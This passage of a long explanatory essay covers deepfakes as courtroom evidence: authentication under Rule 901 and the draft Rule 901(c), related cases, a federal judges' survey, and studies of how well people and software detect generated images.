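Diamantis and colleagues test the existing rules against a worst case, "deepest fakes", which they define as fakes that are free to make and that no examination of the content could ever expose. They argue that even these would leave courts no worse off than oral testimony always has, because lies are also free to tell and sound just like the truth. In the research they cite, people correctly tell lies from true statements about 54 per cent of the time, and watching the speaker's demeanour doesn't help much.

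Courts used to avoid deciding whether a witness was lying. In the eleventh century an accused person might have to carry a hot iron for nine paces, and infected burns three days later proved guilt. After the church withdrew its support for ordeals in 1215, juries had to decide the facts, but the law came to protect them from liars by banning whole classes of witness. Parties to a case, their spouses, convicted criminals and atheists could not testify. Legislatures began to repeal these bans in the 1840s. Since then courts have let nearly everyone testify and relied on cross-examination and other evidence to show who is lying.

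Diamantis and colleagues want courts to treat recordings the same way. In their example, a woman films her dog doing a trick and accidentally catches a car crash in the background. She doesn't know either driver, testifies that she hasn't altered the video, and brings the phone with the file still on it. Someone could generate such a video from a typed prompt, but she has no reason to do so and lie about it under oath. A rule that excluded every recording that could be fake would be harsher than the old bans, which never barred all witnesses from testifying. Diamantis and colleagues say that if courts ever need an exclusion, it should cover only recordings from people with a motive to lie.

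This is a convincing argument against throwing out the dog video. It also reverses Rini's picture, as Diamantis and colleagues acknowledge, because testimony now supports recordings. But Rini feared exactly this, that recordings would be reduced to the status of testimony. Even if courts can survive the change, they lose something. If the driver and the cyclist contradict each other and the only clip comes from the cyclist's own phone, the jury must again choose between two people's words, which it does badly.

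The comparison with lying also fails when an honest person presents a fake. Suppose the householder's nephew is a friend of the cyclist and has replaced the clip in her account. She testifies truthfully that she downloaded it that evening, and cross-examination reveals nothing wrong with her testimony. The rules against hearsay often require a lawyer to call the person whose words a witness repeats, but Rule 901 does not require whoever made a file to appear. The company can still investigate the nephew, but only if it has some reason to think of him.

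### Whether jurors can adjust

Cheng concedes that in the short term some jurors will not know how good fakes are and will trust video too much. He compares this to other mistakes juries make. Psychologists have found that eyewitness identifications are less reliable than most people think, yet courts generally have no special rule for them and rely on cross-examination, experts and occasional warnings to the jury.

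The comparison with eyewitness testimony does little to help Cheng's argument. Jurors have heard eyewitnesses for centuries and still overrate them, so long exposure to a kind of evidence evidently does not guarantee that jurors know how often it is reliable. New Jersey also eventually adopted special measures for eyewitness testimony when, as Cheng notes, its supreme court in 2011 required both jury instructions on eyewitness reliability and a hearing before the judge.

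Jurors seem unlikely to learn what share of video evidence is fake. Most of what they know about fakes comes from social media and the news, where the share is different from that in court. A juror who believes a clip seldom finds out later whether it was genuine. Diamantis and colleagues accept that this is a "bumpy period" in which fakes are multiplying faster than public awareness of them. Jurors could also become too sceptical. Capra mentions a fear that they will come to expect sophisticated technical proof for every video, which would be hardest on people who can't afford an expert. Diamantis and colleagues call juror scepticism the system working as intended. That is fair if the scepticism matches the real rate of fakes, but they offer no reason to expect a close match.

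A good foundation reduces the error a juror makes by relying on an outdated base rate. In the example above, a juror who still uses the old rate puts the probability that the trustworthy householder's clip is genuine at 99.9 per cent when it should be 96, a difference that will rarely change a verdict. With no witness, the same juror puts the probability at 99 per cent when it should be 60.

### Clips nobody can vouch for

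The existing rules are therefore least reassuring when no witness can vouch for a clip. Cheng's two theories lead to different results in these cases. If courts returned fully to pictorial testimony, they would lose the film of the robbery in *Taylor*, since nobody could swear to what it showed. That film was especially useful because nobody could describe that part of the robbery from memory. Courts can keep such footage only if they continue to accept evidence about the process that produced it. That works well for a bank or a council with a maintained system, staff who can testify and no obvious reason to forge anything.

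An anonymous upload has none of this. The proponent can point to details that fit the known facts, as Rule 901(b)(4) allows, but a forger who knows those facts can put them in the prompt. Diamantis and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because if a fake differs from a genuine recording only in that the event never happened, checking the recording requires proof of the event, which the recording was supposed to provide. They suggest looking for other evidence, such as a hospital record or a second witness, and often there will be some. But the more of it there is, the less the clip adds. Where there is none, a judge might exclude the clip or a jury might ignore it, and either decision could be right under the rules but leave a true account of the accident unheard.

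### Jurors who distrust the witness

Cheng thinks the traditional rules can handle deepfakes. He worries instead about which people jurors will believe. If proof rests on trust, members of groups that jurors distrust will struggle to be believed, and experts may have the same trouble with jurors who distrust the medical or scientific establishment. In a polarised country, jurors may start from such different base rates that they cannot agree on which sources to believe. He considers this the real threat to the legal system and doubts that any rule of evidence can remove it.

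In his model, the two problems are less separate than he suggests. The table shows that the two jurors who disagreed about the householder were less than one percentage point apart at the old base rate, so the clip settled their disagreement. At the new base rate they are 27 points apart. Jurors distrusted witnesses long before image generators existed, but that distrust mattered less when there was a recording that nearly everyone accepted. It matters more as trust in a recording comes to depend on its source rather than on the medium.

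Police forces widely adopted body cameras because people mistrusted officers' testimony, and Cheng offers this as an example of switching to another form of evidence when one loses trust. He expects mistrust of images to push courts back towards witnesses who vouch for them. But the witnesses for body-camera footage will usually be police employees, so a juror who wanted the footage because she doubted the police would have to take their word that it is genuine.

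## The case for a new court rule on fabricated recordings

The low threshold in Rule 901(a) lets an honest witness put a fake in front of a jury, as when a householder vouches for her doorbell clip without knowing that her nephew has swapped it. Some judges and legal scholars think that this threshold made sense only while forgery was hard. When the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, anyone who wanted to fake footage of a street accident had to stage the accident and film it.

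A witness who recognises a voice can also satisfy the rule. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal case in Virginia about a settlement agreement, the plaintiff offered a recording of a phone call and the defendant called it a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because someone who knew the defendant's voice identified it. In an April 2026 memorandum to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra discusses the case and argues that this is too little proof, because a cloned voice can fool people who know the real one.

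Reformers therefore want a judge to examine suspect recordings before jurors see them. Capra points out that judges will see the problem repeatedly and can learn from it, and that they already screen expert testimony this way. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, distinguished AI fakes from older forgeries in a May discussion, according to minutes attached to his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He said that AI fakes are easy to make and hard to detect, and that a juror who has watched or heard one will find it difficult to disregard.

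Cheng argues that jurors will adjust, but Capra replies that fakes will deceive many of them in the meantime. He adds that a base rate applies equally to a fake video and a genuine one, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. That is a fair reply, though cross-examination and other evidence can already distinguish the two under the present rules. A new rule would change who must be persuaded, and how firmly, before the jury sees the recording.

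### Corroboration, balancing or a ruling by the judge

John LaMonaca proposed in 2020 that a party should be able to demand a hearing before a court admits photographic evidence. The party offering the evidence would then have to corroborate it from other sources. This would work for the doorbell clip if the baker's delivery records or a hospital record supported it. But a party could demand the hearing for any photograph, and a passer-by who was alone on the street may have nothing else to support her picture.

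Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, put the first burden on the opponent, the party objecting to the item. In their original version, the opponent had to show that the item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The proponent could still get it admitted by showing that its value as evidence outweighed its prejudicial effect. This is odd, because a recording that is probably fake has little value to weigh. Their revised version required the opponent to present only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find fabrication, but it kept the balancing test. A judge can hardly estimate a clip's value without first deciding how likely it is to be genuine, yet the test leaves that question implicit.

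The law professor Rebecca Delfino made the most far-reaching proposal in 2023. Under it, the judge alone would decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic, and jurors would have to accept the ruling. They would not have to disregard a fake they had already watched, but they would be bound by the judge's mistake even if they noticed something wrong with a clip.

| Rule | What the opponent must show first | What the proponent must show | Who decides whether the item is genuine |
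|---|---|---|---|
| Existing Rule 901(a) | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine | The jury |
| LaMonaca | Nothing beyond asking for a hearing | Corroboration from additional sources | The jury, after the hearing |
| Grossman and Grimm, revised | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it fabricated or altered | Value as evidence outweighs prejudicial effect | The jury, if the judge admits it |
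| Delfino, 2023 | No set showing | Enough to satisfy the judge | The judge |
| Draft Rule 901(c), May 2026 | Enough for a reasonable jury to find that generative AI fabricated it | More likely than not authentic | The judge, and then the jury |

### The working draft of Rule 901(c)

The committee's draft applies when the party opposing an item claims that generative AI fabricated it "in whole or in part". The opponent must first present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". Rule 901(a) sets its low threshold in nearly the same words, so the opponent's burden at this stage is about as light as the proponent's is now. If the opponent fails to meet it, the ordinary rule applies. Otherwise, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

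Under this second standard, which lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, the judge must personally believe that the item is probably genuine. According to a draft note that would accompany the rule as guidance, testimony from somebody who knows the subject will ordinarily not be enough, because that person may sincerely mistake a fake for the real thing.

The draft also covers items that courts normally accept without a witness, such as newspapers. An opponent must usually give notice before trial, so that the dispute over authenticity doesn't interrupt it. After the judge admits an item, the opponent can still tell the jury that it is fake. Furman compared this to a case where a defendant says the police forced him to confess. The judge rules on that claim first, and the defendant may then repeat it to the jury.

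### The doorbell clip under both rules

A bare claim that anyone could have generated the doorbell clip gets the delivery company nowhere under either rule.

Now suppose the company's lawyer produces the log that places the van four miles away, and also learns that the cyclist's friend, the nephew, had the householder's password and an account with a video generator. For illustration, let the judge start from the lower base rate of the previous section, at which 60 per cent of such clips are genuine. The householder's testimony is worth a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, since she cannot rule out a swap. Suppose also that the company's evidence is six times more probable if the clip is fake than if it is genuine. The odds that the clip is genuine are then

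(0.6 / 0.4) × 1.5 × (1 / 6) = 0.375

which is a probability of about 27 per cent.

The judge still admits the clip under Rule 901(a), because a reasonable jury could doubt the log. Under the draft rule, the company has met its first burden, so the cyclist must now raise the probability that the clip is authentic from 27 per cent to above one half. The 27 per cent already includes the householder's word, so the cyclist needs other evidence.

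The doorbell's manufacturer might be twenty times more likely to have a matching original upload if the clip is genuine than if it is fake. Finding one raises the odds that the clip is genuine to 7.5 to 1, a probability of about 88 per cent, and the judge admits the clip. Without such a record she excludes it. If her estimates are sound, excluding a hundred clips like this one keeps out 73 fakes but also 27 genuine recordings.

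Those 27 will not be a random selection. A householder whose camera company deletes uploads after a month cannot produce such a record, and neither can a witness who received the only copy through a messaging app. The draft therefore favours people whose recordings come from well-kept systems, as the silent witness theory already does.

### Who can make the first showing

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, asked how an opponent could produce evidence of fabrication if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra conceded the difficulty but suggested looking outside the content, for instance at the device a file came from or the other files around it. The company's evidence in the doorbell case is of this kind. The company needed a location log and a reason to investigate the nephew to get it, and a cyclist falsely accused by a fake clip might have neither.

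Furman raised the opposite worry, that the first showing might be too easy because a defendant could simply swear that he is not the man in the government's video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient, but the draft sets no standard for when a sworn denial is enough. If it usually is, anyone willing to lie under oath could force the other side to prove its recording is authentic, which would raise costs in many trials. But a truthful person who was home alone when the fake event supposedly happened could not trigger the inquiry if a sworn denial is never enough. The committee would do better to settle this in the rule's text than to leave it to each judge.

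Limiting the rule to generative AI causes further trouble. Delfino supported the limit in a report that Capra quotes, arguing that a broader term would expose ordinary sharpening of security footage to needless challenges. But an opponent who can show that a clip is false may not know how it was made. If the nephew had used conventional editing software, the lower threshold would apply to an equally false clip. Judge James Dever, who chairs the parent committee, asked why the stricter test should cover only AI fakes, and Furman wondered about extending it to all fakes. Capra was reluctant because that would unsettle established law on matters such as social media posts.

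The definition is also broader than it first appears. It covers a system that imitates its input data to create "derived synthetic content", and the draft applies even to items that are only partly fabricated. The phone software that turned a grey smear on a number plate into a crisp 8 arguably fabricated part of the photograph in this way. A lawyer could therefore use the draft to challenge an honest photograph of the accident, even if the only question at trial was whether the van had mounted the kerb.

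Some members agreed with Pfefferkorn that courts can manage with the existing rules, and added that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime. Shapiro predicted that a special rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also expected judges to excuse criminal defendants from giving notice. The committee's federal public defender disagreed. He thought the problem was coming to the federal courts and wanted to publish the draft for comment.

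The draft rule applies only if the opponent objects, so it offers no protection when a judge issues a restraining order before hearing from the other side, as judges often do. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told NBC News, in an interview that Capra quotes, that his wife could clone his voice, take a threatening message to any courthouse and get a restraining order against him.

### Telling jurors that nothing can be trusted

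A lawyer with no evidence against a particular clip can still tell jurors that fakes are everywhere and that they should doubt whatever they see. The draft rule doesn't directly regulate this tactic because it covers only challenges to specific items. The note argues that judges already have the means to stop a general claim that "you can't believe anything you see".

If a party offers evidence for such a broad claim, the judge can exclude it under Rule 403 as distracting and confusing. The note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a courtroom demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message. The defendant had not connected the demonstration to any message in his own case. If a lawyer makes the claim in argument, the judge can use her general power to control what lawyers tell jurors. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a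 federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

These powers are only useful if judges exercise them. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa man on trial for sexual abuse argued throughout that a video of the abuse might be a deepfake, though he had no evidence of it. The appeals court rejected his challenge to the video's admission. It also said that the question affected how much weight the video deserved, not whether it was admissible, which Capra reads as implying that defendants may put such arguments to a jury. A federal judge in California ruled similarly in *United States v. Martinez* (2026), refusing a defendant's request to inspect wiretap equipment but leaving him free to tell jurors that the recordings were fabricated.

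The note's position also conflicts with Cheng's. Cheng thinks jurors need to know roughly how common fakes are, and that a general warning is one way to tell them. Capra objects that this would let lawyers routinely cast doubt on genuine evidence, and calls the essay "nihilistic". Both have a point. Some jurors may still think that only film studios can fake a video, but a lawyer defending a client is not a reliable source on how common fakes are. A short instruction from the judge, like those some courts give on eyewitness testimony, could correct that mistake without suggesting that the clip in the case is fake.

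### What 931 judges reported

Between 15 and 30 January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges about deepfakes, and 931 of them (45 per cent) responded. Fifteen judges said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten of them had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

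Furman's report explains that the committee treated this figure as a reason to wait. The figure is decent evidence that judges were not spending much time on deepfake disputes, but much weaker evidence of how many fakes there were, because the survey counted accusations. The fifteen would include any genuine video that somebody called fake and omit any fake that everybody accepted.

If half of the 28 challenges were aimed at actual fakes, and opponents challenge one fake in ten, then parties offered about 140 fakes in the responding judges' cases. If opponents instead challenge one in two, the number is 28. If every challenge was mistaken and no fake went unchallenged, it is zero. The survey is compatible with all three numbers, and the number of challenges becomes a weaker guide to the number of fakes as fakes get better.

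The record of these challenges is patchy. When the researchers tried to trace them, only four judges gave enough detail to identify a case. One case concerned a zoomed-in clip from a video already in evidence. In another, the expert report alleging manipulation arrived too late for the court to consider it. The docket for a third had no record of a dispute. The survey also left out state courts, which handle most family disputes. Judge Erica Yew of California told NBC News that she knew of no place where courts could record encounters with fake evidence, and that she thought such evidence was more common than public reports suggested.

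Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 82 per cent said they would require some initial showing from the challenger, as the draft does. When these judges described what they would want, 42 per cent mentioned minimal evidence such as an affidavit, the most common answer. A further 35 per cent would accept a reasoned argument, and only 3 per cent insisted on an expert. Furman's fear about sworn denials therefore seems realistic.

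Of the fifteen judges who had faced a challenge, five wanted the rules amended, compared with 55 per cent of those who had not. The problem may be easier to handle than judges expect before they face it, but fifteen judges are too few to show that.

### Fabrications and accusations in actual cases

The fourth traceable case, *United States v. Hernandez* in Texas, was the most serious. A confidential informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, and an innocent person was under indictment because of it until prosecutors had the case dismissed, without explanation on the docket. The truth came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026) stresses in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that generative AI produced the material.

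The case is a strong argument that fabricated recordings can do grave harm, but a weak one for Rule 901(c). Federal indictments come from grand juries, which do not have to follow the rules on authentication. No party had occasion to challenge the material, and no judge ruled on it. If the case had reached trial, the draft rule would have applied only if the defendant could point to generative AI as the source.

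In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, Judge Victoria Kolakowski spotted the plaintiffs' fabricated evidence herself. She compared two videos of a supposed witness with another exhibit that showed the real woman. The people in the two videos spoke in a monotone, their mouths did not match their words, and their accent and gestures did not match the real woman's. Somebody had also pasted a man in colour into a black-and-white picture from a doorbell camera. File data for one video listed an iPhone 6, but making the video the way the plaintiffs described would have required a much newer phone. Kolakowski dismissed the whole lawsuit as a punishment.

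Capra accepts that such a severe penalty may deter some litigants. But he calls the fake one of the worst ever, and although the judge caught the crude forgeries, she remained suspicious of other exhibits that she had no "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine. Capra thinks his draft rule would have helped because the plaintiffs would have had to prove those exhibits genuine. That is true only if the defendants had first found some evidence against the exhibits.

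Baseless accusations take up courts' time too. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over a scuffle at a Las Vegas casino claimed that someone had altered the footage to add words he never said. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the recording. The police supplied a sworn statement, the casino's owner supplied a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. Under a rule like 901(c), she might have rejected it without considering the other evidence, provided she found that the jolt could not support a finding of fabrication.

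*Matter of M.S.* (2026) shows how far a court may go without such a rule. A New York family court had considered videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held by four votes to three that nobody had properly authenticated them. The furniture in the videos matched the room, but the majority gave this little weight because fabricated videos often start from real pictures of real places. It also noted that a person who had possession of the videos had technical skills.

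The majority was right about the furniture, because a fabricated scene can contain real details, such as a real street sign in a generated accident. Its suspicion of the person with technical skills is harder to defend. In her dissent, Judge Madeline Singas complained that a litigant could now force the other side to call an expert just by alleging a deepfake, and she quoted the federal draft as a more sensible approach. In abuse cases the recording may be the only evidence apart from a child's word, so wrongly excluding it can do as much damage as wrongly admitting it.

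Capra told the committee that his draft would change the results in both *M.S.* and *Burnley*, in opposite directions. In New York, it would have protected the videos until somebody produced evidence of fabrication. In Virginia, it would have required more than a familiar voice, assuming that the defendant's denial counted as evidence. In *Amyda*, the video would still have been admitted. For most recordings, the reform would mainly confirm that an accusation of fabrication without evidence has no effect, and this may be the more useful part of the reform.

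### A generated video that fooled nobody

An Arizona case shows that the influence a generated video can have is a separate problem from fakery. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister played a video in which a generated likeness of her brother addressed the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the likeness first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It later spoke to Horcasitas about forgiveness and called the video a true representation of Pelkey.

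The judge said he "loved that AI", CBS News reported at the time, and sentenced the defendant to ten and a half years. On appeal, the state and the victim's family argued that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos families play at sentencing hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed. On 30 September 2026 it upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing because the video wasn't reliable, CBS News reported in *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*.

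Rule 901(c) does not cover such a video. It was exactly what the family said it was, so its authenticity was not in question. The problem was that Pelkey had never spoken those words, and his face and voice gave them more force than they would have had in a letter from his sister. Viewers can learn from a label that a picture does not record a real event, but they still won't know how much to discount their emotional response to it.

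The video moved an Arizona judge, and reformers want judges to screen recordings. The judge was not trying to spot a fake, so the case doesn't show that judges would be bad at that. But it does suggest that experience on the bench offers limited protection against being swayed by a convincing face.

### After the Boston meeting

In May the committee decided against publishing the draft for public comment and planned to question technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. The meeting took place in Boston on 15 October 2026, the date given in PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. Its agenda also included draft Rule 707, which would set a reliability test for openly acknowledged AI output when no expert presents it. LCJ, a group that speaks for corporate defendants and their lawyers, described the meeting's purpose in *Suggested Topics and Questions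 for Consideration* as deciding whether either rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable.

OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish whether recordings are genuine, and IBTimes UK headlined its report *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Such a warning from a company that makes generators supports the reformers' premise that jurors cannot be expected to recognise a fake. It also weakens their remedy, because judges may have no reliable test either, and an opponent who cannot detect the fake may never get past the draft rule's first step. Hearings would then have to rely mainly on evidence about a file's origin.

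The draft has not become law, and its adoption now looks less likely. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports disagreement over burdens on litigators and over how to define AI, and describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027. In May, Furman said that even if the draft were published that summer, the rule would not take effect until 1 December 2028, and that waiting for the autumn meeting would add another year. The earliest realistic date is therefore December 2029. Keeping a finished text in reserve saves drafting time, but the rule would still have to go through comment and approval.

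Canada's Evidence Act sets a similarly low threshold, requiring only evidence capable of supporting a finding that an electronic document is what it is purported to be. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines on AI mainly advise courts on their own use of it, so they do little to settle a dispute over a recording.

Some American states are moving faster than the federal courts. Capra's memorandum mentions efforts in New York, California and Texas, and Louisiana already has a law. Since August 2025, it has required lawyers there to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it, and has forbidden them to offer evidence without disclosing any artificial manipulation that they know about or should know about. These duties apply to the side offering the evidence, even if nobody has objected. In the doorbell case, the cyclist's lawyer would have a reason to ask who else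 had the householder's password, which the company might never have thought to do.

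## Whether people or software can tell generated pictures from recordings

Louisiana now requires lawyers to verify a recording before offering it as evidence. A lawyer might do this by looking at it closely or running it through a detector, software that estimates from a file's content whether somebody generated or altered it. If either method works well, photographs and videos keep much of their value as evidence. Otherwise, the lawyer needs another reason to trust a picture, such as a witness, a reliable sender or a signed record of the file's origin.

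How often people and software can tell generated pictures from recordings depends heavily on which generator made the fake and on what has happened to the file since. Grossman and Grimm (2025) write in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* that even computer scientists now find it nearly impossible to tell authentic content from fake, but the experimental results are less uniform.

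### Hits, false alarms and calibration

The hit rate is the share of generated pictures that a viewer or a detector labels as generated. The false-alarm rate is the share of recordings that get the same label. Neither rate is much use alone, since a viewer who labels every picture as generated scores 100 per cent on both. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of recordings correctly accepted, on which guessing scores 50 per cent.

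Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio of a "generated" verdict.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When well-calibrated viewers say they are 80 per cent sure, they are right about 80 per cent of the time. An insurer could work with a clerk who is often unsure whether a picture is generated, as long as she knows when she is guessing.

### Photographs of dented cars and spoiled food

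Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested people on the kind of photograph insurers receive. They collected 200 genuine pictures in ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food, torn clothing and receipts. An AI model described each picture, and six image generators each made a new picture from the description, producing 1,200 fakes in all. Then 136 adults without specialised forensic training judged twenty pictures each, half of them genuine. Participants could not zoom in.

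Excluding the 5 per cent of answers that were "unsure", participants labelled 65 per cent of generated pictures and 36 per cent of recordings as generated. A "generated" verdict therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8. Detection rates varied widely by generator. Participants caught 93 per cent of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but 51 per cent from Flux-2-Max and 48.5 per cent from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image.

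Tan and colleagues call the last two figures indistinguishable from chance. That slightly understates participants' ability, because they called only 36 per cent of genuine photographs fake, a lower rate than for Google's fakes. But the resulting likelihood ratio is about 1.35, so if an insurer began with an even chance that a picture was fake, a participant's judgement that it was fake would raise that chance only to 58 per cent.

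People also made different mistakes with different subjects. They rejected 51 per cent of the genuine receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper, but missed 43 per cent of the fakes showing damaged electronics. Looking for longer didn't help. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes each. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy, which rose from about 30 per cent near the bottom of the confidence scale to 82 per cent at the top.

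The researchers gave all 1,400 pictures to four general-purpose AI models that accept images, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the models called a real photograph fake, but they caught only 32 to 58 per cent of the generated pictures, and an average of 6 per cent of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image. A "generated" verdict was therefore strong evidence that a picture was fake, but a "real" verdict was almost no evidence that a picture from the best generator was real or fake. The models' stated confidence was misleading. When GPT-5.1 reported its highest confidence, it was right 29 per cent of the time, partly because it usually answered "real" and six in every seven pictures were fake.

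Asking several models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. All four models missed the same 39 per cent of the fakes; if their errors had been independent, they would have all missed only about 10 per cent. People tended to misjudge different pictures from the models. One participant judged a picture of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes to be fake, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four models accepted it as real. Even so, both the people and the models were wrong on 15 per cent of the pictures.

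Newer models are better at detecting generated pictures, at least of faces. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults on portraits made by two generators in July 2025. People in their twenties were right 88.5 per cent of the time and people in their sixties 66 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a balanced accuracy of 92.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5 detected every fake but also labelled 23 per cent of the genuine photographs fake, the opposite fault to the one Tan and colleagues found. Whether a genuine photograph is labelled fake can therefore depend on which model is used.

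The portraits were clean files from generators that were already a year old. The experiment shows that software can outperform people on a fixed set of pictures, but not that it can remain accurate as new generators appear.

### Whether expertise, training or a warning helps

Capra's case for letting judges vet recordings depends on judges getting better at it. *The Authentication Illusion*, an article by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, gives some reason to doubt that they will. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), 1,783 adults, among them judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio, where they tended to accept fakes, and below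 chance on video and text, where they tended to reject genuine items.

Legal training made no difference. Participants' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and they were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Taking the test made them less confident, but the drop was only weakly related to how badly they had done, so the least accurate participants did not learn that they were worse than the others.

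Results below chance should be treated with some caution. The 28 items covered four media, an average of only seven each, so a few genuine clips that looked odd could pull the video score below 50 per cent. This problem affects the finding about legal training less, since lawyers and everyone else took the same test. The finding is also plausible because court work trains people to question witnesses rather than examine images for signs of fakery.

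Specific training can help a little. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a half-hour lesson on typical flaws in generated pictures, such as malformed hands, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent, mainly because the analysts accepted more of the genuine photographs. Earlier courses on faces had often made people accept fewer of the real ones. In one experiment that Kamali and colleagues describe, training raised the share of generated faces that people detected by nearly 20 points but lowered the share of real faces they accepted by 5 points.

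The analysts took the course in 2024, when generators made more of the mistakes it covered. A lesson about garbled lettering is little help with a generator that spells correctly, and it could mislead a viewer who takes correct spelling as a sign that a picture is genuine.

A warning alone seems to help less than training. Tan and colleagues told their participants beforehand that some of the pictures might be AI-generated, and the hit rate on the best generators was still only about half. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which a written checklist of flaws, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement.

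### False claims in the format of evidence

Outside a laboratory, nobody usually asks viewers whether a picture is fake. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May – For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious media together, notes that most experiments use a fixed set of items and an explicit test. People who scroll past a picture will probably be less alert than participants in those experiments.

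For *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had image generators present false claims in ten formats, including newspaper pages, television news, official documents, phone alerts and documentary photographs. Twenty people each rated 100 of these images from 1 to 5 for how convincingly they resembled authentic evidence. Pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored consistently high across the formats.

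The raters saw no genuine newspaper pages or alerts, so we can't tell from the scores whether real ones would have done any better. Nobody measured whether the raters believed the claims, either. But the experiment does show a problem with Harris's advice to judge a picture by its source. The masthead that seems to identify the source of a generated newspaper page is itself generated.

### What a detector measures

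Many detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of photographs and generated pictures. They learn to use any difference between the two groups, which may be a faint pattern in the pixels, an unnatural texture or an incidental difference in how the pictures were collected.

Other detectors look for a trace that generation is known to leave. Most current generators do their work in a compressed representation, which a component called a decoder then turns into pixels. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, studies what happens when software compresses and decodes a finished picture once more. A generated picture has already been through a decoder, so it hardly changes, while a photograph changes more. The score is

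s(v) = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

Here v is the picture, R(v) is the copy that comes back from the decoder, and φ is the list of numbers a vision network uses to describe a picture. The cosine is 1 if the two descriptions point in the same direction, so a high score means the picture barely changed and is probably generated.

Pandey set the threshold so that the method would wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine photographs. It detected between 94 and 100 per cent of the output of four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion when it used the exact decoder that had made the pictures, but only between 7 and 42 per cent when it used a nearly identical one. The trace is therefore specific to the decoder that made the picture. An investigator needs that same decoder, which is difficult to obtain if a company keeps its generator private.

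Trained detectors have a similar weakness, because they learn patterns specific to the generators in their training data. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that a detector called B-Free was 98.9 per cent accurate on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. It was 72.1 per cent accurate on pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image 2, and only 60.2 per cent accurate on those from the slightly older GPT Image 1.5.

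Compression also erases the traces that detectors look for. These are tiny regularities among neighbouring pixels, and ordinary file compression saves space by discarding such fine detail. When Pandey resized pictures and saved them again as compressed files, a trained version of his detector lost between 19 and 27 percentage points. Social media and messaging services routinely resize and compress everything people upload, so insurers and newsrooms seldom get files in a condition that suits a detector.

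Software may also score well on a test for reasons unrelated to how the pictures were made. Pandey found that in Chameleon, a widely used collection, every genuine photograph was 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated pictures was. Software could get a nearly perfect score by measuring the width.

### Detectors on pictures that fooled people

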